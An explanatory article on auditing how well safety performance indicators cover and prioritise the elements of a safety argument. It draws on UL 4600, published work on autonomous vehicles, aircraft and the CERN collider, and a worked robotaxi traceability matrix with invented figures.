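# Auditing the coverage and priority of an indicator set against a safety argument

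## Safety arguments and the indicators that watch them

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough to operate in a stated use and setting. It consists of a safety argument, which is the structured reasoning behind that conclusion, and the evidence for it, such as test reports and design reviews. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear energy keep safety cases current for as long as a system runs. Makers of self-driving vehicles also write them, as have a few AI developers.

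Once a system is in service, its operator collects field metrics, such as hard braking events per thousand kilometres or months since the last camera calibration. Only some of these bear on the safety argument. A coverage audit checks which parts of the argument could become false without any metric revealing it. A priority audit checks whether the operator most closely watches the parts that most of the safety depends on.

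### A pedestrian detector and its argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, work through a simplified safety argument for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians and other objects. Its central claim is that the object detector meets a particular safety requirement. A claim is a statement supported by further claims or evidence. This one is supported partly by how the developers built the detector and partly by testing. The testing branch divides into three further claims: the detector passed the relevant tests, the tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and the test vehicle is representative of the car on the road. Test reports provide the evidence at the lowest level.

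An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it. For example, the designers may have assumed that people cross the road at crossings, without testing this or perhaps even writing it down. If the assumption is wrong, the test results mean much less. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence fail. "The manufacturer has fitted a different camera since the tests" is a defeater because the test report would then be accurate only for vehicles with the old camera. Claims, assumptions, defeaters and the conditions under which evidence stays valid are all argument elements.

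Real safety arguments have many parts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. The safety case is large even though they deliberately kept the range of driving conditions minimal. The process they followed yields 34 items of evidence.

### How an accepted argument becomes false

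A safety case written before deployment consists partly of predictions. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out that some of these are wrong from the first day. Others become wrong later because the developers update the software, a component wears, or the streets change.

A real vehicle's design made a similar assumption about crossings. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, as Fortune (2019) reported. The radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental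 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road, with Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The crash is good evidence that an assumption of this kind can go unexamined in a design, although it is poor evidence about accepted safety cases because the car was a prototype with an operator aboard whose inattention was the probable cause.

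Gradual change is harder to notice. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe practical drift, in which staff relax safety margins little by little to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway centreline. A failover function must disconnect the network when its position estimates go wrong, and it did so in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. The operator then wants aircraft to clear the runway faster and lets the function act later than the design specified. The function fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. With those failures in the risk model, the estimated probability of the aircraft running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, and the risk category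 stays at "Low". When the operator also lets emergency braking start later, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the starting figure, and this can happen before any aircraft has left the runway.

Repairs bring new claims, which can also be false. Waymo recalled its robotaxi software in December 2025 after vehicles had driven past stopped school buses, and said it had fully deployed the correction by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The claim that the update solved the problem is now in doubt, although a query is not a finding and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*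 (2026) similarly warns that even a well-built safety case for an AI model "degrades silently" without a mechanism for keeping it valid.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). In a dynamic safety case, monitoring results lead to changes in the safety argument after deployment. Ten years later, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues still found practical applications scarce in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025).

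### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

To monitor a safety argument, an operator needs a rule for deciding which measurements count as indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) provides one for UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Its four-part definition describes a safety performance indicator as "a metric supported by evidence" that is compared with a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case".

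- **Metric.** This is a value, often a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. It may also describe the development work, for instance defects per thousand lines of code.
- **Measured evidence.** The value has to come from measurement. A failure rate that an engineer has calculated from theory does not qualify.
- **Threshold.** A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough or dangerous, depending on what the other sensors pick up. The threshold settles that question for a particular vehicle in a particular setting, and the comparison comes out true or false. Koopman and Kane call a false result a violation.
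- **Tie to a claim.** Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case. A true result supports the claim and a false one counts against it.

In the pedestrian example, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose counting missed pedestrian detections per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet. Their threshold is the miss rate from testing plus 10%. If testing had produced 10 misses per 1,000 miles (an invented figure), the operator would have to respond to any rate above 11. Denney and Pai also state explicitly the exposure over which the operator counts, as in at most 2 failures of the failover function in 10 taxi operations, or at most one runway overrun in a million.

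Most of what a company measures does not meet this definition. Smooth cornering, for example, is an ordinary performance metric that matters to passengers. It might correlate with crashes, since poor control might cause both crashes and rough cornering. But Koopman and Kane count it as a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it and someone has set a threshold. Aviation uses the term more loosely. *Safety performance indicators*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, cites the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which includes any measure that expresses the level of safety achieved and does not mention a claim.

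An indicator tests a claim, often over a long period and many vehicles, while an onboard safety monitor protects one vehicle in the moment. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learned components, describes such a monitor as observing the vehicle and its surroundings, checking them against safety constraints and triggering a protective action when a constraint might be broken. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A car that covers 100,000 km a year would need a thousand years to drive that far, so determining whether an incident was the budgeted one or part of a worsening trend requires the fleet's history. Some indicator violations will also shut a vehicle down, but many call for no action in the car where they occurred.

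### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already occurred, such as collisions. Leading indicators reveal problems before they lead to harm or incidents. One example is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect, since the other sensors will usually prevent an accident. In the taxiing example, the count of runway overruns would have stayed at zero throughout the drift, but the failover function failed 4 times in 10, immediately exceeding its limit of 2.

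Leading indicators give earlier warning than lagging ones, but they depend on an inference. Missed detections, for example, matter only if they lead to collisions, and somebody has to show that they do. Lagging indicators need no such link because they measure harm directly, for example by counting collisions, but when the harmful events are rare, collecting enough data to draw a conclusion takes a very long time.

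### Why a normal reading does not prove the claim

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that if the indicator is false, so is the claim. They add that the claim can also be false while the indicator is true, because the indicator does not catch every way the claim can fail.

An indicator can record no violations while the component it monitors gets much worse. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that has to detect traffic cones at roadworks. Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. The indicator records a violation only when the detector misses at least half of the cones present in a video frame. If the detector deteriorated until it found only 60% of the cones in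 every frame, the indicator would still record no violations. Frames without any cones also count as satisfactory. Under the paper's formula, ten frames without a violation give a belief of 10/(10 + 2), about 0.83, that the indicator holds, and the update rule then raises confidence in the claim. A production system could use a stricter threshold, but some deterioration would still be too small to cross it. Herd and colleagues treat the absence of violations as weak evidence that accumulates slowly, and let any violation cut confidence immediately.

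An indicator can also read normal by chance when the claim it monitors is false. If the true rate were twice the budget of one incident per 100 million km, and incidents were independent of one another, the fleet would still have a 41% probability of recording one incident or none over 100 million km.

A simulator records the position of every object, so any pedestrian the detector missed can be identified. On the road, the operator can count a miss only if another sensor, a human reviewer or an accident reveals it. If lidar is used to check the camera, a pedestrian missed by both is not counted. A metric is blind if it keeps reading normal after the element of the safety argument it should track has become false.

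A crossed threshold does not always show that a claim is false. A fleet whose true rate is exactly the budgeted one incident per 100 million km has a 26% probability of recording two or more over that distance, which is why Koopman and Kane tell operators to look for a trend. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow an operator to rebut a crossed threshold, for example by showing that other subsystems compensate for the missed detections. The conclusion also depends on which claim the indicator belongs to. If the requirement permits 20 misses per 1,000 miles, testing showed 10 and the fleet now records 12, the claim that the detector performs as it did in testing has failed, but the claim that it meets its requirement still holds, with less margin than before.

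Coverage is the extent to which indicators monitor the argument elements that could become false in service. A normal reading does not prove its claim, so an auditor cannot assess coverage just by counting the claims that have indicators. The auditor also has to judge how many of the ways a claim could fail its indicator would catch, and how soon. Ratiu and colleagues add that in large safety cases it is feasible to attach indicators to only some of the claims. They consider a set sufficient if it has enough lagging indicators to register every incident and near miss at system level, leading indicators early enough to leave time for a response, and adequate coverage of the important parts of the case. "Enough", "early" and "important" are all open to dispute, so Ratiu and colleagues treat the sufficiency of the indicators as another claim that needs support and can have defeaters.

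### The questions an auditor asks

To find out which parts of a safety argument are monitored, an auditor can draw up a traceability matrix, a table that sets argument elements against metrics. For the pedestrian detector, the fleet's missed detections bear on the performance claim, and reports of hardware changes bear on the claim that the test vehicle is representative. The assumption about crossings may have no matching metric. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest monitoring light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images to see whether the car is driving in the conditions its developers tested, but these measurements would reveal little about where people walk.

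Indicators for different elements of a safety argument can rely on the same measurement. For example, the indicators for the performance claim, the claim that the tests were broad enough, and the assumption that the camera holds its calibration could all depend on one comparison between camera and lidar. A table would show an indicator for each element, but one fault in the lidar could keep all three from raising an alarm.

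Criticality measures an element's importance by how much the risk would rise if the element were false. In Denney and Pai's example, the later failover and the failures it produced multiplied the estimated risk by about 1.5, and the later braking brought the total multiplier to fifteen. An overdue camera calibration may raise a car's risk very little, since other sensors can compensate. A wrong assumption about where people cross could raise it more, because the software that predicts their paths relies on that assumption whichever sensor detected them.

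## What the UL 4600 standard requires of an indicator set

UL 4600 requires developers to include indicators in the safety case and act on them once vehicles are on the road. Underwriters Laboratories, a US non-profit standards body that now publishes as UL Standards & Engagement, issued the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the aim was to standardise how companies explain that their vehicles are safe. The first edition contains no driving test.

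The second edition of UL 4600 came out in March 2022, and the third, from March 2023, is still current in late 2026. The third edition extended the standard to driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Engineers still use UL 4600 to build safety cases, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving.

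### Clauses and prompts

Chapters 5 to 17 set out what a safety case must contain. Each numbered clause states a requirement, and most clauses have prompt elements, which are more detailed points for the developer to address. Ratiu and colleagues list five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. The first four run from strongest to weakest, and a pitfall warns of a known mistake.

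Clause 8.4.1, for example, concerns the claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft of the first edition, the evidence must include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports where there are none). The developer may add other metrics and has to argue that the measured rates are good enough.

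The prompts are a minimum. Under the scope statement of the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own items. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a developer may also leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle.

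### The clauses on indicators

Chapter 16 deals entirely with metrics and indicators, and several other chapters refer to them. The table follows Ratiu and colleagues' account of the 2023 edition.

| Place in the standard | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Clause 16.1.1 | Include indicators in the safety case |
| Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Define the indicators |
| Note 16.2.2.6.2 | Use leading indicators as well as lagging ones |
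| Clause 16.3.1 | Collect indicator violations and metric data |
| Clause 16.3.2 | Improve the vehicle on the basis of indicator data |
| Clause 16.3.3 | Use data from other metrics to check and improve how well the indicators predict |
| Prompt 5.4.3.2 | Use indicators to support evidence about behaviour that is difficult to reproduce |
| Prompt 6.5.1.3 (highly recommended) | Estimate the remaining risk from leading metrics, then compare the estimate with lagging results |
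| Note 9.1.4.6.3 | Link indicator data to the configuration it came from |

The meaning of clause 16.1.1 depends on what counts as an indicator. In 2021 the standard defined one broadly, as a performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane proposed their narrower definition because people tended to use the term for metrics that had little to do with safety. The 2023 edition uses their wording, so an auditor can now remove any metric that lacks a threshold or a claim from a company's list.

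Note 16.2.2.6.2 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The British transport research company TRL came to a similar view in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, which considers how a future UK regulator could measure automated vehicle safety. It concludes that traffic safety statistics are not enough by themselves and that leading indicators yield much larger datasets.

Prompt 5.4.3.2 applies when a test result is hard to repeat. For instance, a detector might fail only when low sun reflects off a wet road at a certain angle, and engineers may never recreate those conditions on a test track. Fleet data then has to show whether the original evidence still holds.

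Prompt 6.5.1.3 and clause 16.3.3 both concern whether leading indicators predict harm. Under the prompt, the developer checks predictions against what later happened and recalibrates. The clause also covers metrics that are not indicators. For example, if rough cornering turned out to precede near misses, the operator could make it an indicator.

The note on configurations can determine whether an indicator works. The pedestrian detector's threshold is 11 misses per 1,000 miles. Suppose that cars with the original camera drive 90% of the miles and miss 10 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, while cars with a replacement camera drive the other 10% and miss 18. The fleet average is 10.8, so the operator sees no violation. Separate figures for each camera would show that the replacement exceeds the threshold.

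### Koopman's four kinds of indicator

In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman sorts the indicators in the first edition of UL 4600 into four kinds. One kind measures system-level outcomes, such as the number of collisions. It also includes near misses and traffic violations, since a vehicle that has very many of them will probably cause harm eventually.

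Other indicators detect ineffective risk mitigation, including faults and hazards that occur more often than the designers assumed. Koopman describes a car with two redundant computers. The designers assume one failure a year, but one of the computers is failing every ten minutes. The people in the car may not notice, because the other computer keeps it running. Suppose that a restart takes one minute and that the two computers fail independently. If each failed once a year, both would be down together about once in 260,000 years of continuous operation. With one failing every ten minutes, both would be down together about once in five years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have roughly 200 double failures a year.

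Indicators of surprise are meant to detect situations that the designers did not foresee. One such indicator is how often an object's classification switches back and forth, for example between pedestrian and bicycle. The Uber software in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman the car struck. If it had done the same with other pedestrians on earlier test drives, a count of such changes could have exposed the weakness before the crash.

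Koopman's remaining kind of indicator covers recovery from faults, meaning how often the vehicle resorts to a fail-safe or fallback mode and how often that mode works. If the designers assumed that a fallback works 99% of the time and it works only 90%, it fails ten times as often as they expected. If the vehicle also needs the fallback twice as often as they expected, there are twenty times as many failures.

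An auditor can use the four kinds as a quick first checklist. In the aircraft taxiing example, runway overruns are a system-level outcome, and failures of the failover function concern recovery. With only those two indicators, the operator would have no measure of how often the position estimates are wrong, or of surprises such as runway markings new to the neural network.

An indicator set can pass the checklist and still leave a claim in the safety argument unmonitored. The operator of the pedestrian detector could have an indicator of every kind by counting collisions, missed detections, flickering classifications and failed emergency stops. None of these would directly show that a workshop had fitted a different camera, even though that change would undermine the claim that the test vehicle represents the fleet. The auditor has to go through the claims to find such a gap.

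### Three goals for coverage

Ratiu and colleagues organise coverage around the safety argument. They set out the reasoning for using indicators as a separate argument, whose top claim is that the indicators keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life. To support this claim, developers have to show that they define the indicators systematically, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond adequately. Coverage is part of defining the indicators, and the three conditions for a sufficient set appear there as numbered goals.

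Goal 1.1.1.1 concerns lagging indicators. When the top claim of a safety case fails, no further layer of protection remains, so the operator needs to detect every system-level failure.

Goal 1.1.1.2 concerns leading indicators and the time they leave to react. Claims lower in the argument fail more often, but other safety mechanisms usually contain the effects, so these failures can serve as warnings. The warning time depends on fleet size. Suppose a fault causes one collision per 5 million km on average, and the company needs 30 days to diagnose and correct it. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would take six months on average to reach its first collision. A fleet of 1,000 would take 18 days, so an indicator that usually gives enough warning in the small fleet would often give too little in the large one.

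Goal 1.1.1.3 concerns the important parts of the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues divide this goal into six sub-goals derived from clauses of the standard and leave the list open for additions from company rules or other literature.

### Testing the goals against four challenges

Ratiu and colleagues then look for reasons why their own argument might fail. Four of their challenges concern coverage.

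| Challenge | What it disputes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | That any set of indicators can be sufficient | The system is too complex and its surroundings too open and changeable |
| CC2 | That lagging indicators capture every system-level failure | An indicator catches only some of the ways its claim can fail |
| CC3 | That leading indicators predict losses in time | Nobody can guarantee their predictive power in advance |
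| CC4 | That indicators cover all important parts | The safety case is too large |

CC1 would defeat any claim of sufficiency if a sufficient set had to detect every possible failure. A developer can instead aim to limit how often unforeseen situations arise, which is the purpose of Koopman's indicators of surprise. If a fleet drove for 300,000 hours without a surprise, and surprises arrived at a constant rate, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one per 100,000 hours. But this works only for surprises that a person or system notices. If every sensor missed a pedestrian, for example, no classification would flicker. CC1 therefore still holds for failures that leave no trace in the data, and the three goals don't limit how many such failures are acceptable.

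CC2 is weaker for serious collisions than for near misses, because serious collisions are hard to overlook. A car that passes very close to a pedestrian it hasn't detected may record an ordinary trip. Goal 1.1.1.1 calls for an indicator to address every near miss, so the developer would need another source of data, such as roadside cameras or reports from the public.

The answer to CC3 is to calibrate leading indicators against actual losses, as prompt 6.5.1.3 recommends. Calibrating them well takes time and requires many of the losses they are meant to prevent. Suppose an operator expects one collision for every 1,000 near misses, and the true figure is one for every 500. After 3,000 near misses, it expects three collisions. There is a 15% chance that it will have had three or fewer, which would make its prediction look sound even though the true risk is double. After 10,000 near misses,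 the chance of seeing no more than the predicted ten collisions is only about 1%, but by then the fleet will have had around twenty. Simulation and data from other fleets can reduce the number of losses needed, provided they resemble the operator's own conditions.

The third goal covers only the important parts of the case, so CC4 does not defeat it as worded. But CC4 makes the goal depend on how the developer decides what is important. The six sub-goals refer to topics in the standard and give no way to compare two claims within a topic. A developer could satisfy all six and still have chosen to monitor the claims that would be less dangerous if false.

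Ratiu and colleagues describe their argument as an initial step and have not yet validated it in practice, though they propose further indicators for detecting when a set falls short. They do not challenge the dependability of data collection because they consider it less uncertain than the rest of the argument. That seems generous, since a car that stops sending data also stops reporting violations, and an operator who does not check for missing data cannot distinguish this from safe driving.

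### What the standard leaves to the developer

UL 4600 sets no percentage of claims that must have indicators and no method for ranking claims by importance. Ratiu and colleagues report neither in their account of the clauses on indicators. This fits a statement by the publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, when the first edition appeared, that the standard did not define pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk. The scope statement of that edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), adds that it mandates no specific methods for producing most of the documents it calls for. For example, any reasonable approach to producing a list of hazards can be acceptable.

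One developer might therefore attach indicators to 20% of its claims and another to 60%, and both might conform if they could justify their choices to an independent assessor. This freedom suits a standard that covers cars, trucks and other autonomous products with very different designs. It also lets a developer favour claims for which it already has data and present them as the important ones.

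Prompt 6.5.1.3 comes closest to a basis for ranking. A developer who follows it estimates the risk that remains after mitigation, and could recalculate that risk as if a particular assumption were false. The increase would be the assumption's criticality. None of the clauses that Ratiu and colleagues describe requires this recalculation.

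## Matching each part of the argument to its metrics

UL 4600 lets developers choose which claims get indicators, so an auditor needs the traceability matrix to find the elements of the argument that have none. Each row is an element, each column is one of the operator's metrics, and each cell has a note on how the metric bears on the element. The auditor first extracts the elements, decides how finely to split them, and records how someone could observe each one, then fills in the cells.

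Starting from the metrics is easier but less reliable, because an auditor can usually find a claim for each metric to support and may never notice a claim that needs a metric nobody collects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that existing approaches to monitoring often use whatever information is available, or rely on engineering judgement alone.

The rest of the audit uses the example of a fictitious robotaxi company, with invented figures. Its safety argument for pedestrian detection has ten elements, A1 to A10, several of which resemble those in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's pedestrian detector. The company collects four metrics, M1 to M4.

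### Extracting the elements

Many safety cases include a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, assumptions, evidence, background information and the reasoning steps that break a claim into smaller ones. The auditor can begin by copying the claims and assumptions into a table. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, recommends that claims, evidence and assumptions be traceable to their source, so each row should give the identifier of the node or document it came from.

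Collecting assumptions by node type misses most of them. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a published case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams. The case has 506 nodes, made up of 146 claims, 105 defeaters, 70 items of evidence, 184 nodes of other types and only one assumption, but the engineers assumed much more. For example, the claim that certain absorbers can safely take up stray particles depends on the beam having its normal particle density, which the absorbers do not control, and the team recorded this dependence as a defeater.

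Other teams use assumption nodes more freely. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2018) includes part of NASA's safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. That part has 41 claims and eight assumption nodes. One of the assumptions is that nobody attempts an automated landing in a crosswind.

For the collider, an auditor would start with 322 candidate rows: the claims, defeaters, items of evidence and single assumption. Most of the other 184 nodes are reasoning steps, background information and status markers. These 184 also include 29 justifications for why a set of smaller claims is enough to support a larger one, which are worth checking because they can be wrong. The auditor will remove some of the 322 rows because nothing that happens in service could make them false or show that they were already false. The auditor should record the reason for each removal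 so that others can dispute it.

The auditor also has to ask what must stay the same for each item of evidence to remain valid. One item in the collider's case cites a protocol that prevents an experiment from starting while the graphite block that absorbs discarded beams may be too hot. That evidence holds only while staff follow the protocol and the temperature readings are right. Under the SCSC guidance, authors should justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim, but many such differences arise only after they have finished writing the case.

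The robotaxi's test report is valid only if five conditions hold. Driving conditions must stay within the tested range (A2), and the vehicle must match the test platform (A3) and run approved software (A4). Technicians must calibrate the camera on schedule (A5), and the camera must not drift beyond its limits between calibrations (A6).

Unstated assumptions take more work to find because no node lists them. At each reasoning step, the auditor can ask what else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. The robotaxi's camera and lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and the company concludes that both will miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. This follows only if the two sensors fail independently (A7). If the lidar missed half of the pedestrians that the camera missed, the combined rate would be 1 in 200. Other unstated assumptions are that pedestrians behave as the path-planning software's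 model predicts (A8) and that remote staff answer within 20 seconds when a car is stranded (A9).

It helps to involve people who know different parts of the system. Four people wrote the collider's case, each taking one subsystem, and they met regularly to review one another's work. They found six places where the argument for one subsystem depended on the argument for another. All six lay beneath defeaters, which suggests that asking how a claim could fail is a good way to find what it depends on.

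Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the result. Viger and colleagues counted 108 relevant defeaters, of which the team had correctly identified 102, or 94%. Of the six misses, the team had written down two but dismissed them as irrelevant, and had recorded three as claims, so only one was entirely new. The 94% is probably too high, because the experts were commenting on a finished argument and the count leaves out any defeaters that neither group thought of. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for systems less mature and less well documented than the collider.

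### Deciding how finely to split them

"The vehicle matches the test platform" could take up a single row or twenty rows, one for each component. A workable rule is to split an element if its parts can become false separately and detecting each failure takes a different observation. Calibration and drift get separate rows because a camera calibrated on time can still drift a week later if its mount is loose. Splitting the approved-software element by module would add nothing if a single version number covers all the modules.

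In the collider's case, splitting matters for the claim that the interlock system will pass on the signal to discard the beam in less than 100 microseconds. The claim has four defeaters, each describing something that could block or delay the signal, such as damage to the transmission loop. Measuring the response time could expose any of the four, but only when the system next had to pass on the signal. An inspection might find a damaged loop sooner. If each defeater had its own row, the auditor would notice that the response time gives no advance warning of the damage, instead of seeing a metric for the whole claim and moving on.

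Finer splitting takes longer, and safety cases vary greatly in size. Viger and colleagues compare their safety case with seven others, which range from 14 to 513 nodes. Denney and Pai mention an argument of well over 2,000 nodes that their colleagues at NASA produced for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft.

*A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023) derives 19 indicators from the collider's case. A matrix with 322 rows and 19 columns has 6,118 cells, too many to consider one at a time. Working row by row is quicker. For each row, the auditor asks what observation would show that the element is false, then looks for a metric that provides it. At ten minutes a row, this would take about 54 hours, or seven working days, compared with the 91.9 working days spent building the case.

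The auditor should decide how to split the argument into elements before checking which metrics exist. Otherwise, they may be tempted to divide the well-monitored elements into many rows and group the unmonitored ones together, which makes the monitoring look more complete than it is.

### Ways to observe each element

Next, the auditor records how someone could find out that an element had become false. Some elements can be tracked with a continuous metric, such as the time remote staff take to answer each call. Others depend on an event report, such as a workshop's notice that it has replaced a camera, or on a periodic inspection. Some cannot be observed in practice. For example, the claim that a car would stop safely if both redundant computers failed at once could go untested for the whole life of the fleet.

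This entry should describe the best practical observation, regardless of what the company collects now. Software can measure camera drift from the images, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include such a measurement among their monitors. The robotaxi company has only maintenance records. By comparing the two, the auditor can see that the company could learn of excessive drift much earlier.

Relying on event reports assumes that people file them. If a workshop replaces a camera and tells nobody, the company's records look the same as if nothing had changed. The same is true of faults that staff notice at the depots where the cars park and charge. The robotaxi's tenth element is therefore that depot operators report the faults they find (A10). An inspector could test this by comparing the faults mechanics discover with the reports on file.

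### Filling the cells

The auditor needs to know which metric reading would count against an element of the argument, so a tick in the cell is not enough. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table of monitoring requirements, which has nine entries, is a good model.

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test result by 10% |
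| Observed operating conditions | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar | Images fall outside the test distribution |
| Vehicle change reports | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
| Software bug reports | Software errors found in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of such an error |
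| Incident reports | Reports from vehicle operators | Incidents related to object detection | Notice of a possibly hazardous incident |
| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since last calibration | More than six months |
| Camera drift measurements | Drift in the images | Rate of drift | Rate exceeds the design assumption |
| Detection software update | Software version | Change to the detection software | Car runs a version without approval |
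| Lidar error status | Lidar health | Availability | Lidar sends no output to the detector |

The counter-evidence is the information that would undermine part of the argument. The monitor is where to look for it, the criterion is what to look at there, and the trigger is the point at which the operator has to respond. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count both sensors and office procedures as monitors, so a maintenance log qualifies. They chose the 10% margin for missed pedestrians because the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing and they did not want every small deviation to raise an alarm. They also expect the operator to review every criterion regularly, even when none has reached its trigger.

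Some of these triggers need more detail before an auditor could accept them. "Outside the test distribution" does not specify how far outside an image has to be, or how many such images should set off the trigger. A single photograph of an oddly coloured road surface probably should not, but 5% of a week's images probably should. Three of the triggers are notices, so they work only if somebody sends them.

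The auditor can test a proposed cell by trying to state a reading that would contradict the element. Rees and colleagues trace one of the collider's indicators to the claim that control room staff will learn of any failure in the detectors that monitor beam losses. In one place they word the indicator as a statement that a failure "would be reported to the control room", which repeats the claim and measures nothing. Elsewhere they give a usable version, in which the number of unreported critical failures must stay below one per run. Counting unreported failures requires a source other than the reports, and the collider's system for analysing recorded data after each run might supply the count.

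Another of their indicators is the number of times electronics in the tunnel discard the beam because energy levels are out of range. It has no threshold, so under the UL 4600 definition it is only a metric. The auditor can still enter it in the matrix, with a note that nobody has decided how many would be too many.

The metrics in the robotaxi's cells are marked as direct if they measure the element itself, or indirect if they measure something that would probably change if the element became false. M1 is the rate at which the camera and lidar give different results on whether a pedestrian is present. M2 is the set of vehicle change reports, M3 is an automatic check of the software version, and M4 is the set of maintenance records.

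| Element | Best practical observation | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The detector misses pedestrians no more often than in testing | Continuous metric | Indirect | – | – | – |
| A2. Driving conditions stay within the tested range | Continuous metric | Indirect | – | – | – |
| A3. The vehicle matches the test platform | Event report | – | Direct | – | – |
| A4. The car runs approved software | Continuous metric | – | – | Direct | – |
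| A5. Technicians calibrate the camera on schedule | Periodic inspection | – | – | – | Direct |
| A6. Camera drift stays within limits | Continuous metric | – | – | – | Direct, up to six months late |
| A7. Camera and lidar fail independently | Periodic inspection | Indirect | – | – | – |
| A8. Pedestrians behave as modelled | Continuous metric | – | – | – | – |
| A9. Remote staff answer within 20 seconds | Continuous metric | – | – | – | – |
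| A10. Depot operators report faults | Periodic inspection | – | – | – | – |

The company uses the maintenance records to check both calibration and drift, but each needs its own criterion. For calibration, the trigger is six months since the last service. For drift, the trigger might be a camera adjustment of half a degree by the technician. If a mount comes loose a month after a service, the car could drive for another five months before anyone measures the drift. The note "up to six months late" records the longest possible delay.

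M1 is indirect in all three of its rows. A rise in disagreements could mean that the camera is missing more pedestrians, that the car has entered unfamiliar conditions, or that the lidar is reporting pedestrians who are not there. M1 is also relevant to independence, although a pedestrian missed by both sensors causes no disagreement.

### Reading the matrix by row and by column

The auditor reads along the rows to find the elements that have no metric. In the robotaxi's matrix, these are pedestrian behaviour, how quickly remote staff answer, and fault reporting by depot operators. All three depend on what people do, while the seven elements with a metric concern the car, its equipment and the conditions it drives in. The company's engineers probably chose metrics that the vehicle and the workshop already produced. A blank cell doesn't show how much the element matters, so the auditor has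 to judge that separately.

Answering time would be the easiest of the three to monitor. A call centre's software normally logs how long each caller waits, so the company may already have the data without having connected it to the safety argument. The auditor should therefore ask other departments what they record before concluding that a metric does not exist.

Each column shows how many elements a metric serves. M1 serves three, M4 serves two, and M2 and M3 serve one each. If M1 stopped working, three elements would lose their only metric.

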